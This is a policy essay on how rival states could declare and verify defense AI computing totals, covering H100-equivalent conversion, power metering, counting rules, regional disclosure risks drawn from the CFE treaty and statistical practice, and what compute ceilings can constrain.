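Two rivals in an agreement would need a conversion table that both accept. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body proposes changes to technical definitions, and either the United States or China can veto them. This protects each side from the other, but it also lets a side that benefits from an outdated table keep it. Suppose a proposed change gave memory more weight and raised the H200 from 1 to 1.3. A state with 40,000 H200s would gain 12,000 H100-equivalents without buying anything. If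 a ceiling applied, the change might put that state in violation, so it would use its veto.

It would help if the formula set each new chip's rating from its measured speed, so that states did not have to negotiate it. Revisions could apply only to chips that a state acquires after the change. Measuring the speed of an ordinary commercial chip is not difficult. The January 2026 export rule requires a third-party laboratory in the United States to confirm each chip's performance before it goes to China, and a neutral laboratory could do the same for the table. A chip that a state designed in secret for its own military is harder to rate, because submitting a sample reveals the design. The table could give any untested chip the rating of the fastest chip on the list, much as START I usually counted missiles at their largest tested load. The owner could then keep the design secret or submit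 a sample and declare a lower total.

### Counting electricity

A total in megawatts would need no conversion table and would reveal nothing about chip designs. Outsiders can also partly observe a facility's power supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the smallest facility that satellites can find, using the rule of thumb that 10 megawatts supplies roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

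That figure depends on where the power is measured. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw at most 7 megawatts. The servers also contain ordinary processors, fans and network cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses Nvidia's server specifications to estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, which would make 12 megawatts for 10,000. The building uses more power for cooling and loses some in conversion. If that added 20 to 50 percent, the whole facility would draw between 14 and 18 megawatts. The same 10,000 chips could therefore be declared as 7 megawatts or as 18, and if states declared power for whole facilities, one with an efficient building or a cold climate would appear to have less computing power than another with the same chips. An agreement that used megawatts would have to specify the point of measurement.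 The input to the servers is probably the best choice, because it excludes the building's cooling, which varies with climate.

A limit on electricity would also have to specify whether it covers the power a cluster can draw or the power it does draw. A limit on actual use leaves idle chips out of the total. A limit on capacity includes them, but it encourages a state to install more chips and run each one below full power. This generally reduces a chip's speed by a smaller percentage than its electricity use, so the state would get more computing from the same megawatts.

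The main weakness of counting megawatts is that chips keep getting more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that performance per watt rises by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a state that always has the latest chips could declare 10 megawatts every year while its computing power grew from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 16,000 after one year, about 41,000 after three and about 105,000 after five. The estimate may be too high. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's speed and draws up to 1,000 watts, so it is about 1.6 times as efficient, but it came out roughly two years later. At that pace, the state would need about six years to reach 41,000. On the faster estimate, the parties would have to lower a megawatt ceiling by more than a third every year to hold computing power constant.

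H100-equivalents are therefore the best unit for the declared figure, and electricity is more useful as a rough check on it. Declaring all three units would make a false declaration harder to keep consistent, but would also reveal more than a ministry might expect. The invented state has 32,000 chips and 50,000 H100-equivalents. A rival that knows the state uses only chips rated at 1 and 2.5 H100-equivalents can work out from those two figures that it has exactly 12,000 of the faster ones.

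### Three rules for whose computing counts

All five of the invented state's clusters belonged to its armed forces or intelligence services, so nobody had to ask whose they were. Real cases are less tidy. There are three simple ways to draw the boundary:

- An ownership rule counts the chips that a military or intelligence body owns.
- A tenancy rule counts the installed capacity that such a body occupies, whether it owns or rents the machines.
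- A share-of-use rule counts the fraction of a cluster's available time that goes to defense work, whoever the owner is.

The table applies them to seven clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

| Cluster | Ownership | Tenancy | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense ministry's own cluster, always busy | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Region of a commercial cloud reserved for classified work, busy 60 percent of the time | 0 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
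| Contractor's cluster, half its time on defense work | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Weapons laboratory's machine, with 30 percent of its time set aside for weapons work and the rest for civilian scientists | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ministry-owned cluster in an allied country, always busy | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ministry-owned chips in a warehouse | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil cluster that the state may commandeer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
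| Total | 40,000 | 33,000 | 34,000 |

The totals are fairly close only because of the numbers chosen. The three rules give the same result only for the ministry's two working clusters and the one it may commandeer.

**The ministry's own cluster** is easy to count as long as it is busy. If it stood idle half the time, the share-of-use rule would count 5,000. A ministry could then keep a large reserve of unused machines while adding little to its total, and put them to work in a crisis.

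**The commercial region** shows why ownership is a poor test. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract to provide the company's models to the US military in classified settings. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, with OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff involved. OpenAI did not state who owns the machines. If a cloud company does, an ownership rule would leave them out of the American total. Any defense ministry could also shrink its total under that rule by renting machines instead of buying them. A tenancy rule would count a reserved region but could miss a service bought by the query, with no machines set aside. The contract also shows that "defense" needs a precise definition. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would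 need a separate agreement.

**A contractor's cluster** escapes both the ownership and the tenancy rules, because the ministry buys the finished work without owning or using the computer itself. This would be a large gap in China. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of entities that had won more than one AI contract with the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. The Pentagon also has AI contracts with private firms, worth a total of $800 million, with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These figures don't measure how much of the suppliers' computing the military uses, which could be very little.

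Only the share-of-use rule covers this case properly, but applying it requires knowing what the cluster was doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states might check such claims. Secure computers would rerun samples of the declared work, and sensors such as power meters would show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done. They conclude that much of the technology still needs to be built or tested. Until then, a contractor could record a defense job as civil research. The rule would also no longer be mission-blind if it required inspectors to classify jobs.

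How **the laboratory's machine** is counted depends on which bodies the parties regard as military. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so a rule that named only the Pentagon would miss them. If the laboratory is on the list, the ownership rule counts all 10,000 H100-equivalents, including time used by civilian climate scientists or biologists. The laboratory would then have a reason to turn the civilians away, since admitting them would not lower its total. The state could also transfer the machine to a science ministry and reserve time on it. The machine would then count as zero under the ownership rule but still as 3,000 under the tenancy rule.

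None of the three rules settles whether a state's total includes its **clusters on allied soil**. The MIRI register is territorial, which works when almost every country takes part. In an agreement between two rivals, a territorial defense total would let either of them move clusters out of the count by placing them in an allied country that has not signed. Requiring each state to declare the clusters it owns or rents, wherever they are, closes that gap but may create a problem for the host. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Even if that claim was an excuse made up afterwards, it gives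 a host government a reason to object to any declaration that shows its territory in another country's defense total. A single worldwide total for each state, with no breakdown by host country, would avoid this.

Stored chips count only under an ownership rule. A tenancy or share-of-use rule would let a state stockpile chips without limit and install them after the agreement collapsed. New START had the same gap with stored warheads. Scher and colleagues close the gap for chips by applying their rule for broken chips to surplus ones as well. Their definition of a cluster would include seventeen H100s stored in boxes on one shelf.

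**The right to commandeer** civil computing adds nothing to the declared total under any counting rule until the state uses it, though a sudden transfer to the military could far exceed that total. CNAS notes that Chinese law already requires commercial firms to assist military and security organizations, and other governments have emergency powers over industry. But if such powers counted, each state's defense total would be its whole national stock, and the figure would no longer describe its defense sector. By contrast, if a ministry pays a cloud company for first call on 10,000 named H100-equivalents within a day, the amount is definite and the state can report it.

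Outsiders also have a better chance of checking who owns a chip than how it is used at a given time, because ownership shows up in sales records and accounts, and use may not be recorded anywhere outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. This difference is a good reason to base the rule on ownership and contracts, and to accept a rough answer for shared clusters.

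### Military and civil computing in one building

Electricity use is also harder to check when classified and civil computing share a building. Suppose a data center draws 40 megawatts, of which a classified hall uses 10 and civil halls use 30. The power company's meter reads 40, and a satellite image of the cooling equipment suggests a similar figure. If the state declares 10 megawatts for defense, its rival has to take that division on trust. The state could move another 5 megawatts of civil computing, or 5,000 H100-equivalents at the usual rate, to classified work without changing the meter reading or the satellite estimate. Inspectors could install a meter on each hall, but a state that offers only a total usually wants to keep inspectors out.

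The same problem arises on a military base. Radars, workshops and housing use electricity, and so do ordinary servers that run classified networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that non-AI work accounts for more than 80 percent of the power data centers use worldwide. The report recommends against placing AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this "could make verification much more difficult". Foreign inspectors would struggle to get in, and the AI cluster's power use would be hard to separate from the rest of the site's.

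Scher and colleagues recommend that states avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers in declared facilities, although they concede that mixing is now common and that ending it is not strictly necessary. Arms control treaties have required similar separation. START I did not allow intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, and New START generally kept nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type at separate bases.

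The advice seems easy to follow for new civil data centers. But a signals-intelligence cluster already inside a base is unlikely to move, and moving it to a separate building would reveal its location to the rival. A ministry that wants secrecy will prefer mixed buildings because they make military clusters harder to distinguish, which is also why a verifier dislikes them. Electricity use can therefore support a declared defense total only to the extent that military clusters have their own power supply, and many probably won't.

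### A model counting rule

The most practical rule combines ownership and tenancy, and for shared clusters it counts the share that the contract assigns to defense, which keeps inspectors away from the jobs being run. Applied to the seven clusters in the table, it gives 55,000 H100-equivalents, because it leaves out only the civil half of the contractor's cluster and the cluster that the state might commandeer. The rule would still miss a ministry that buys answers by the query from a company that sets no machines aside, and a contractor could understate the defense share in its contract. The rounding in the fourth line limits the gain from small understatements but not from large ones.

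1. **Unit.** The state declares one figure in H100-equivalents, which is the combined TPP of the chips divided by 15,824. An untested chip takes the rating of the fastest chip in the agreed table.
2. **Scope.** The figure covers all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, in any country. It includes chips in storage, and broken or surplus chips until both parties accept that they no longer exist.
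3. **Owned or rented.** A cluster, or a reserved part of one, counts in full if a military or intelligence body on an agreed list owns it or rents it for its sole use on the reporting date.
4. **Shared.** If anyone else owns a cluster and commits part of it to defense work, that part counts, rounded up to the next quarter of the cluster.
5. **Reserve rights.** A general power to commandeer civil computers adds nothing. The state reports any contract that gives a listed body first call on named civil capacity as a separate figure, outside the total.

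## Regional totals and what a number gives away

A state that declares 50,000 H100-equivalents of defense compute can also report how they are divided among its regions, for example 26,000 in the north, 14,000 in the center and 10,000 in the south. This makes the declaration easier to check. A rival with only the national figure would have to find more than 50,000 H100-equivalents in defense clusters to prove the declaration false. With the regional figures, finding more than 10,000 in the south is enough. Regional figures also narrow the search. Analysts who have located 25,000 in the north know that little of the declared compute remains to be found there, and can turn to the center.

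The two governments might also want a ceiling for each region, so that neither can concentrate its chips near a border or on one power grid. Chips on one grid are often close enough together to link cheaply for a single large training run. A regional figure can also be compared with the region's electricity demand, although this check works only for large totals. By the earlier estimate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, the north's 26,000 H100-equivalents would need about 31 megawatts if all the chips were H100s, or 0.6 percent of demand in a region that uses 5,000 megawatts.

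### Zones and flanks in the 1990 treaty

The main precedent for regional ceilings is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in Paris in November 1990. One of its aims was to eliminate "the capability for launching surprise attack" (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993). Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each alliance could keep up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

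With only those ceilings, either alliance could have massed all its tanks along the line between them, so the negotiators drew nested zones, with a lower ceiling for each smaller zone. The table gives the limits on each alliance's tanks in active units. Each alliance could keep a further 3,500 tanks, but only in fenced storage sites.

| Zone | Tanks in active units |
|---|---|
| Atlantic to the Urals | 16,500 |
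| The same area without the flanks | 11,800 |
| Also without Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural military districts | 10,300 |
| Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland | 7,500 |
| The flanks, including Norway, Greece, part of Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania and the Soviet districts around Leningrad, Odessa and the Caucasus | 4,700 |

An alliance could move tanks away from the center of Europe fairly freely, but could not move them toward it once the inner zones were full. The flank limit was the difference between the limits for the two largest zones (16,500 − 11,800 = 4,700), and it restricted how many tanks withdrawn from the center could go to the far north or south.

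The zones applied to tanks, armored vehicles and artillery. Aircraft and helicopters had only the overall ceilings, presumably because they can cross the continent in hours. Location matters little for data centers too, since a cluster in the far north can sort intercepts from the southern border almost as well as one next to it. A regional ceiling on chips therefore does little to prevent surprise, although armed forces may want some small clusters near a front for quick answers. The stronger argument for regional totals is that they make declarations easier to check.

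States in the CFE treaty, however, gave each other far more than regional totals. Every December, each state reported its command structure down to brigades and regiments, along with each unit's peacetime location and its equipment by type. The coordinates were accurate to ten seconds of arc, or about 300 meters. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more, the state had five days to report it. Like New START, the treaty combined aggregate limits with a detailed site register.

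The negotiators accepted bare regional totals for one group of vehicles, the armored personnel carriers of internal security forces such as armed police. Unless these stood at a declared military site, a state had to report only how many there were in each administrative region. This is a closer precedent for a defense total than anything in New START, but the treaty's ceilings didn't apply to those carriers. The rules were stricter for infantry fighting vehicles, which carry heavier guns. A state had to give the location of any that its security forces held, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, those above 1,000 counted toward the limits. The parties seem to have accepted regional sums only for equipment that worried them less. Even then, if a state reported an unusually high number of exempt items for more than two years running, the others could make it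 explain why in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee.

### How the CFE treaty ended

When the ceilings became binding in November 1995, Russia met its overall limits, but *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, records that Russia broke the regional ceiling for the flanks, which included the Caucasus. Russia was then at war in Chechnya. The parties settled the dispute in May 1996 by shrinking the flank zone, in what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the Flank Agreement. A regional ceiling can therefore put a state in violation even if its total is within the limit. Under a regional limit on chips, the same could happen to a defense ministry that moved 15,000 chips to another region after a flood.

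The larger problem was that the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO, so limits on two alliances made less and less sense. *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023) describes how the parties tried to fix this in 1999 by signing an adapted treaty with national and territorial ceilings. The United States and its allies refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. Russia wanted the flank limits removed and objected that the Baltic states and Slovenia were under no limits.

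Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and stopped sharing data and observing the ceilings. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that in 2015 it also stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group. It formally withdrew on November 7, 2023. NATO's members suspended their own obligations a month later, with NATO saying it would be "unsustainable" for them to obey the treaty while Russia did not.

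The CFE treaty had by then eliminated more than 72,000 pieces of equipment. Its regional reports don't appear to have caused its collapse, which had more to do with NATO's expansion and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. But New START's numerical limits outlasted its inspections, while the CFE ceilings did not remain in force after Russia's data exchange ended. Regional limits may be less durable than a single national limit because they depend on borders, alliances and deployments that change.

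### Finding a building in a total

Regional totals also reveal more. Suppose a state reports 40,000 defense chips in one region in January and 65,000 in July. Satellite images from those six months show one new building there with heavy cooling equipment. A rival will conclude that the building holds the 25,000 new chips.

That conclusion could be somewhat wrong, because the change in a regional total has several parts:

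change in total = chips at the new site + chips added at older sites − chips removed or moved elsewhere

If analysts think the older sites can't have gained or lost more than 10 percent of their 40,000 chips, they can infer that the new building holds between 21,000 and 29,000. A good satellite image of the older sites could narrow the range.

The rival can learn more from electricity. At the same 6 megawatts per 5,000 chips, 25,000 H100s need about 30 megawatts at the servers. The same number of B200s would need about 43 megawatts if the power used by the rest of the server rises in proportion. An analyst who can estimate the building's power supply closely enough can therefore guess which chip is inside. The difference matters because B200s would give the state about 57,000 H100-equivalents instead of 25,000.

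The rival can also infer from the total that the building is military. From above, a defense cluster can look like a commercial one. If the declared total had stayed at 40,000, the rival would have concluded that the building was civil or that the report was false. Even a mission-blind total can therefore help a rival work out which buildings are defense clusters, and some ministries may consider that the greater secret.

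Sites that existed before the first declaration are better protected, because the rival sees only their sum. A site built later shows up as its own jump in the reported total, unless the state opens several between reports. After five years of six-monthly regional reports, a rival could have a fairly good list of everything the state had built since the agreement began. A national total has the same weakness, but more buildings go up in a country than in one region over six months, so a jump is harder to match to a building. The yearly national figures for civil plutonium carry even less risk, because most of the material is at a few well-known plants.

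### What a statistical office would refuse to publish

National statistical offices have long had a similar problem. A table of factory output by region may include a region where one company makes nearly everything, and publishing that region's total would reveal the company's output. Offices commonly apply one or more of these rules before they publish a figure:

- **Minimum number of contributors.** The office withholds a total if too few companies contribute to it. The minimum is often three, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.
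- **Dominance.** The office withholds a total if the largest one or few contributors account for more than a set percentage of it.
- **The p-percent rule.** The office subtracts the two largest contributors from the total. If what remains is less than p percent of the largest, the office withholds the total, because the second-largest company could estimate the largest one's figure too closely.

The table applies the same tests to the invented state's totals, using 75 percent as the limit for a single dominant contributor and 10 percent for p. Both values are illustrative. The British guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), allows different solutions for different datasets, so no single threshold is correct.

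| Area | Sites | Total | Largest site's share | Remainder after the two largest, as a share of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 26,000 | 77% | 0% | Withhold |
| Center | 2 | 14,000 | 86% | 0% | Withhold |
| South | 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | Withhold |
| Whole country | 5 | 50,000 | 40% | 90% | Publish |

All three regional totals fail every test, and the national total passes them all. The state couldn't solve this by withholding only the north, because a reader could subtract the other two regions from the national total and get 26,000. Statistical offices that withhold one region therefore have to withhold at least one more.

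A rival government has no figure of its own to subtract from the total, but it may have an estimate for one of the sites. If it estimates that the naval laboratory has 6,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 1,500, it can subtract that from the north's total of 26,000 and conclude that the signals station has between 18,500 and 21,500. An uncertainty of 25 percent about the smaller site becomes an uncertainty of 7.5 percent about the larger one.

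The minimum-count rule gives less protection than it may appear to, even with three or four sites in a region. Offices adopted it when people compiled tables by hand, and it mainly guards against someone who browses tables for revealing entries. It does much less against someone who has picked a target in advance and collects other data about it, as an intelligence service would. Publishing the rule would also reveal that every region in the declaration has at least three sites.

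### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Statistical offices can withhold a risky figure, since nobody's security depends on seeing it. Arms control is harder because the other side needs the figure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models arms control as a bargain in which one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. The paper treats voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, like inspections and overhead surveillance, and notes that reports "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information."

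Their model gives two conditions for a deal. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement. In slightly simplified notation it is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
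- S is the reward for keeping the deal, which the cheater loses if caught.
- G is the advantage of being newly armed.
- k is the cost of trying.
- δ is slightly below 1 and discounts future gains and losses.

With invented values of S = 20, G = 100, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, and δ treated as 1, monitoring has to catch at least 39 percent of attempts. If the state can arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), monitoring has to catch at least 94 percent. If the military advantage is similar, chips that a state can buy and install within months therefore need closer monitoring than silos that take years to build.

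The other condition, the security requirement, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up than to keep the deal. If the transparency requirement calls for more openness than the security requirement permits, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman expect this to happen more often when the limited item is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian equipment, and when it sits beside other secrets. Defense clusters often have all these features. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, likewise argue that the mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for cooperation, since states want to limit the weapon without giving up the civilian benefits.

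Coe and Vaynman's historical cases show how openness can hurt. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspections in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office responsible for both hiding weapons and guarding him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam feared being overthrown, and American officials mistook the resulting obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons. A site register poses a similar danger, which a totals-only declaration largely avoids.

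Britain between the world wars is a harder case for totals. The government resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard." Revealing the shortage might have made France doubt Britain's promise to help defend it. The secret was the quantity itself, which a total reveals. If the invented state declares 50,000 H100-equivalents when rivals believe it has 200,000, it may lose some of the deterrence that their overestimate gave it. It therefore has reason not to declare, and merging regions or hiding sites wouldn't help. If rivals had underestimated it, the declaration might frighten them into building more.

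### Daley's loop

Coe and Vaynman treat the harm from openness as a fixed result of how much a state reveals. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that for AI the harm can grow with time. He considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Even if each report contained only an aggregate, a series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption, hiring, publications and the movement of supplies. It could also keep the reports and analyze them again years later with better AI, so the state has to consider what they might reveal then.

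Daley thinks this creates a loop. A state that fears such inferences reports less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Skeptics in the other government cite that doubt to demand more access, which adds to the first state's fear. Better AI speeds up the loop, because the tools that detect cheating also extract more from the data.

Daley's main remedy is that monitoring should be "filterable". Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already asked how far a technology allows "demonstrable control over information", meaning that a state can show what the monitors did and didn't collect. Daley makes this a requirement for the whole system, which should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The two superpowers did something similar in the 1987 treaty that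 banned their intermediate-range land-based missiles. As Coe and Vaynman describe it, the United States devised a sensor for one production plant that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

A regional total is only partly filterable. If the region has a ceiling of 60,000 H100-equivalents, compliance depends only on whether the state is below it, so a trustworthy "yes" would protect the state far better than the exact number. If there is no ceiling and the purpose is to temper each side's estimates of the other, the number itself is needed and nothing can be filtered out. Filtering also can't stop a rival from comparing the report with its own satellite images, as in the example of the new building. Daley concedes that safeguards inside an agreement cannot limit what intelligence services infer from other sources, and he describes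 filterability against a hostile state as a conjecture.

He does suggest testing whether repeated reports leak information when a rival combines them with other data. A ministry could run this test itself before sending each report, by giving a team of its analysts all the earlier reports and commercial satellite images and asking them to reconstruct the list of sites. If they succeed, a rival probably could too.

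### Large sites are already visible

Supporters of regional totals can reply that most of this exposure has already happened. The rival in the example found the new building by satellite before it learned anything from the total. Daley himself describes data centers and their power sources as visible infrastructure. Coe and Vaynman give a good historical parallel in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited battleships without inspections because the ships were huge, took years to build and could hardly be hidden from spies. If a rival can estimate a site's size to within a third, an extra report does limited harm.

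I find this reply convincing for large, separate sites, though how small a cluster satellites can find is a separate matter.

 It is weaker for small clusters and for those inside mixed buildings, which a ministry has better hopes of keeping secret.

Small clusters get some protection from sharing a region with a large one. If the rival estimates the signals station at 20,000 H100-equivalents, give or take 4,000, subtracting that from the north's 26,000 leaves between 2,000 and 10,000 for everything else in the region. That range is too wide to reveal much about the naval laboratory. A small cluster that is alone in its region has no such protection. Statistical offices worry most about exposing the largest contributor, but a defense ministry would often do better to draw its regions so that a large, well-known site hides the small ones.

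The reply also weakens the case for regional totals. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states that can see enough by themselves need no cooperation. They argue that SALT I succeeded in 1972, after talks on a similar freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964, because satellites had improved in between. If satellites showed defense clusters that well, a regional total would add little for the checker either. A total is useful where the rival's own estimates are poor, but it also gives the most away there.

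### What each remedy costs the checker

A state can blur its regional totals in several ways. The table applies each to the region that grew from 40,000 to 65,000 chips.

| Remedy | What it hides | What the checker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to bands of 20,000 | The rise could be anything from 1 to 39,999 chips | A state at 41,000 could add 18,000 chips without changing its report |
| Reporting every two years | Several new sites may merge into one step | Up to two years of warning |
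| Reporting each figure a year late | The current size and pace of the buildup | A year of warning |
| Merging regions | Which part of the country grew | The narrower search, and any limit on concentration |
| Exchange without publication | The figures, from everyone except the other government | Nothing for that government, but outside experts can't check |

Bands work best with fixed edges. If the state instead added a random error to each report, a rival could average many reports from a stable period and recover the true figure. Fixed edges reveal less, but when a total moves into the next band just as a small site opens, the rival learns that the total is close to the edge.

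**Longer intervals** between declarations make the totals badly outdated when stocks grow quickly. If the region kept growing at the same rate, it would have about 279,000 chips after two years, nearly seven times the last declared figure. A gap that large might be acceptable if the figure were meant only to temper estimates, but it would make a ceiling almost meaningless.

Delaying the reports protects less than it seems to. Satellite companies keep their old images, so when the July figure is published the following year, the rival can compare it with pictures from that July and still work out the size of the new building. The delay only makes that information less useful as current intelligence.

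Larger regions are the most reliable protection against matching totals to sites, but a state with few sites can merge only a few regions before it is left with a single national total. The invented state has five clusters. The usual minimum is three per region, so it can't form two regions and could report only its national total.

**Private exchange** does not weaken the other government's ability to check the figures, and New START shows that rivals can keep such data confidential for years. But it does not limit what the rival learns from the figures, which is usually the main concern. It may also make the agreement harder to defend at home, because legislators and outside experts who can't see the figures have to take their government's word for them. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, points out that politicians as well as engineers decide how much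 doubt is acceptable.

For most rivals, the best combination is probably an exact national total exchanged in confidence every six months and regional totals reported in wide bands once a year. The CFE rule on unusually high numbers would also be useful. If a region jumped two bands in a year, the other government could privately ask for an explanation, and the declaring state could decide how much more to say.

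## What a total can and cannot constrain

Two governments that exchange defense totals can also agree on a ceiling, a maximum that neither total may exceed. Its main purpose would be to keep either side's armed forces from secretly training an AI model that the agreement forbids. The best argument for it has four steps:

- Training such a model takes a very large number of accelerators.
- The declared total covers every accelerator that the military can use.
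- The ceiling is lower than the number that the training run needs.
- If a state breaks the ceiling anyway, the others have time to respond.

Each of the four steps holds only under conditions that a defense total does not guarantee. If all four held, nobody would need to enter a defense cluster or ask what it does, because a ministry can't train a model on chips it doesn't have.

### How many chips a training run needs

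Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × speed × utilization × time

An H100 performs about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, perform

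100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would limit training directly as well as require states to register clusters. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10^23.

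They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training operations instead. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. It is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025. The limit for existing models is stricter because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had openly released many of them. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can forbid anyone to improve them much.

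At the rate above, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours. The invented state's supply depot, which has 2,000 H100-equivalents and spends its days on maintenance schedules, would get there in about two weeks. To keep a 90-day run below the line, a ceiling would have to be

10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 320 chips.

At 2025 prices, 320 H100s cost about $10 million. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization, which together lower the ceiling to about 130 chips. At the original rate, a state willing to wait a year instead of 90 days would need about 80.

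Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several limits, including 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The table uses the same speed and utilization as the first calculation.

| Line, in operations | Ceiling that keeps a 90-day run below it | Time 100,000 H100-equivalents need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 9.5 months |

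### Where a ceiling could bind

A ceiling of 320 chips would make the hypothetical state give up more than 99 percent of its defense compute, including the machines that translate intercepts, and no defense ministry would accept that. A ceiling of 320,000 chips would be far easier to accept and may well be more than most armed forces own, but it would allow thousands of runs a year at the scale MIRI wants to ban.

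Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that someone has to control any capacity large enough to violate an agreement. A ceiling can satisfy this principle by itself only if the permitted stock is too small for the violation. Above that size, the other side has to know how the chips are being used. A defense ceiling can therefore replace monitoring for the very largest training runs, but for anything near MIRI's threshold, a realistic ceiling would barely reduce the need for monitoring.

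A ceiling also limits how fast a state can train, but not the total computation it can eventually use for training. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could still reach 10^27 operations by running for nearly ten months instead of the three months a larger stock would need. MIRI's threshold for unregistered clusters allows the same thing, because 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about two years.

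Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a given ability takes a third as many operations each year. To hold ability constant, a ceiling of 320,000 would have to drop to about 107,000 after one year, 36,000 after two and 12,000 after three. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban much research on AI training, a proposal they call controversial. A count of chips gives no information about research, and if only one side finds a better method, the two sides could have equal totals but very different capabilities.

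An agreement could set a ceiling in advance that falls each year to match the decline. But states would then have to give up working chips every year, based on an average trend, while their armed forces found more uses for them.

### What the same chips can do

Suppose the two sides settle on a ceiling of 100,000. The 3.1 × 10^26 operations available every 90 days could train one general-purpose model, or three hundred models of 10^24 operations each, some for weather forecasting and some for finding flaws in a rival's software. The declared total would be the same in both cases.

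The chips in a declared total may be running models rather than training them. A ministry can use its own cluster to run a model that a company trained on machines outside the defense total. OpenAI's agreement to supply models for classified military use already follows much the same pattern. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement has to control inference too, and that this would need more invasive measures than their draft contains. A ceiling limits how many copies of a model the military can run at once. That could matter for cyber operations, where a state might want thousands of copies working in parallel, but it does little against a use that needs only a few.

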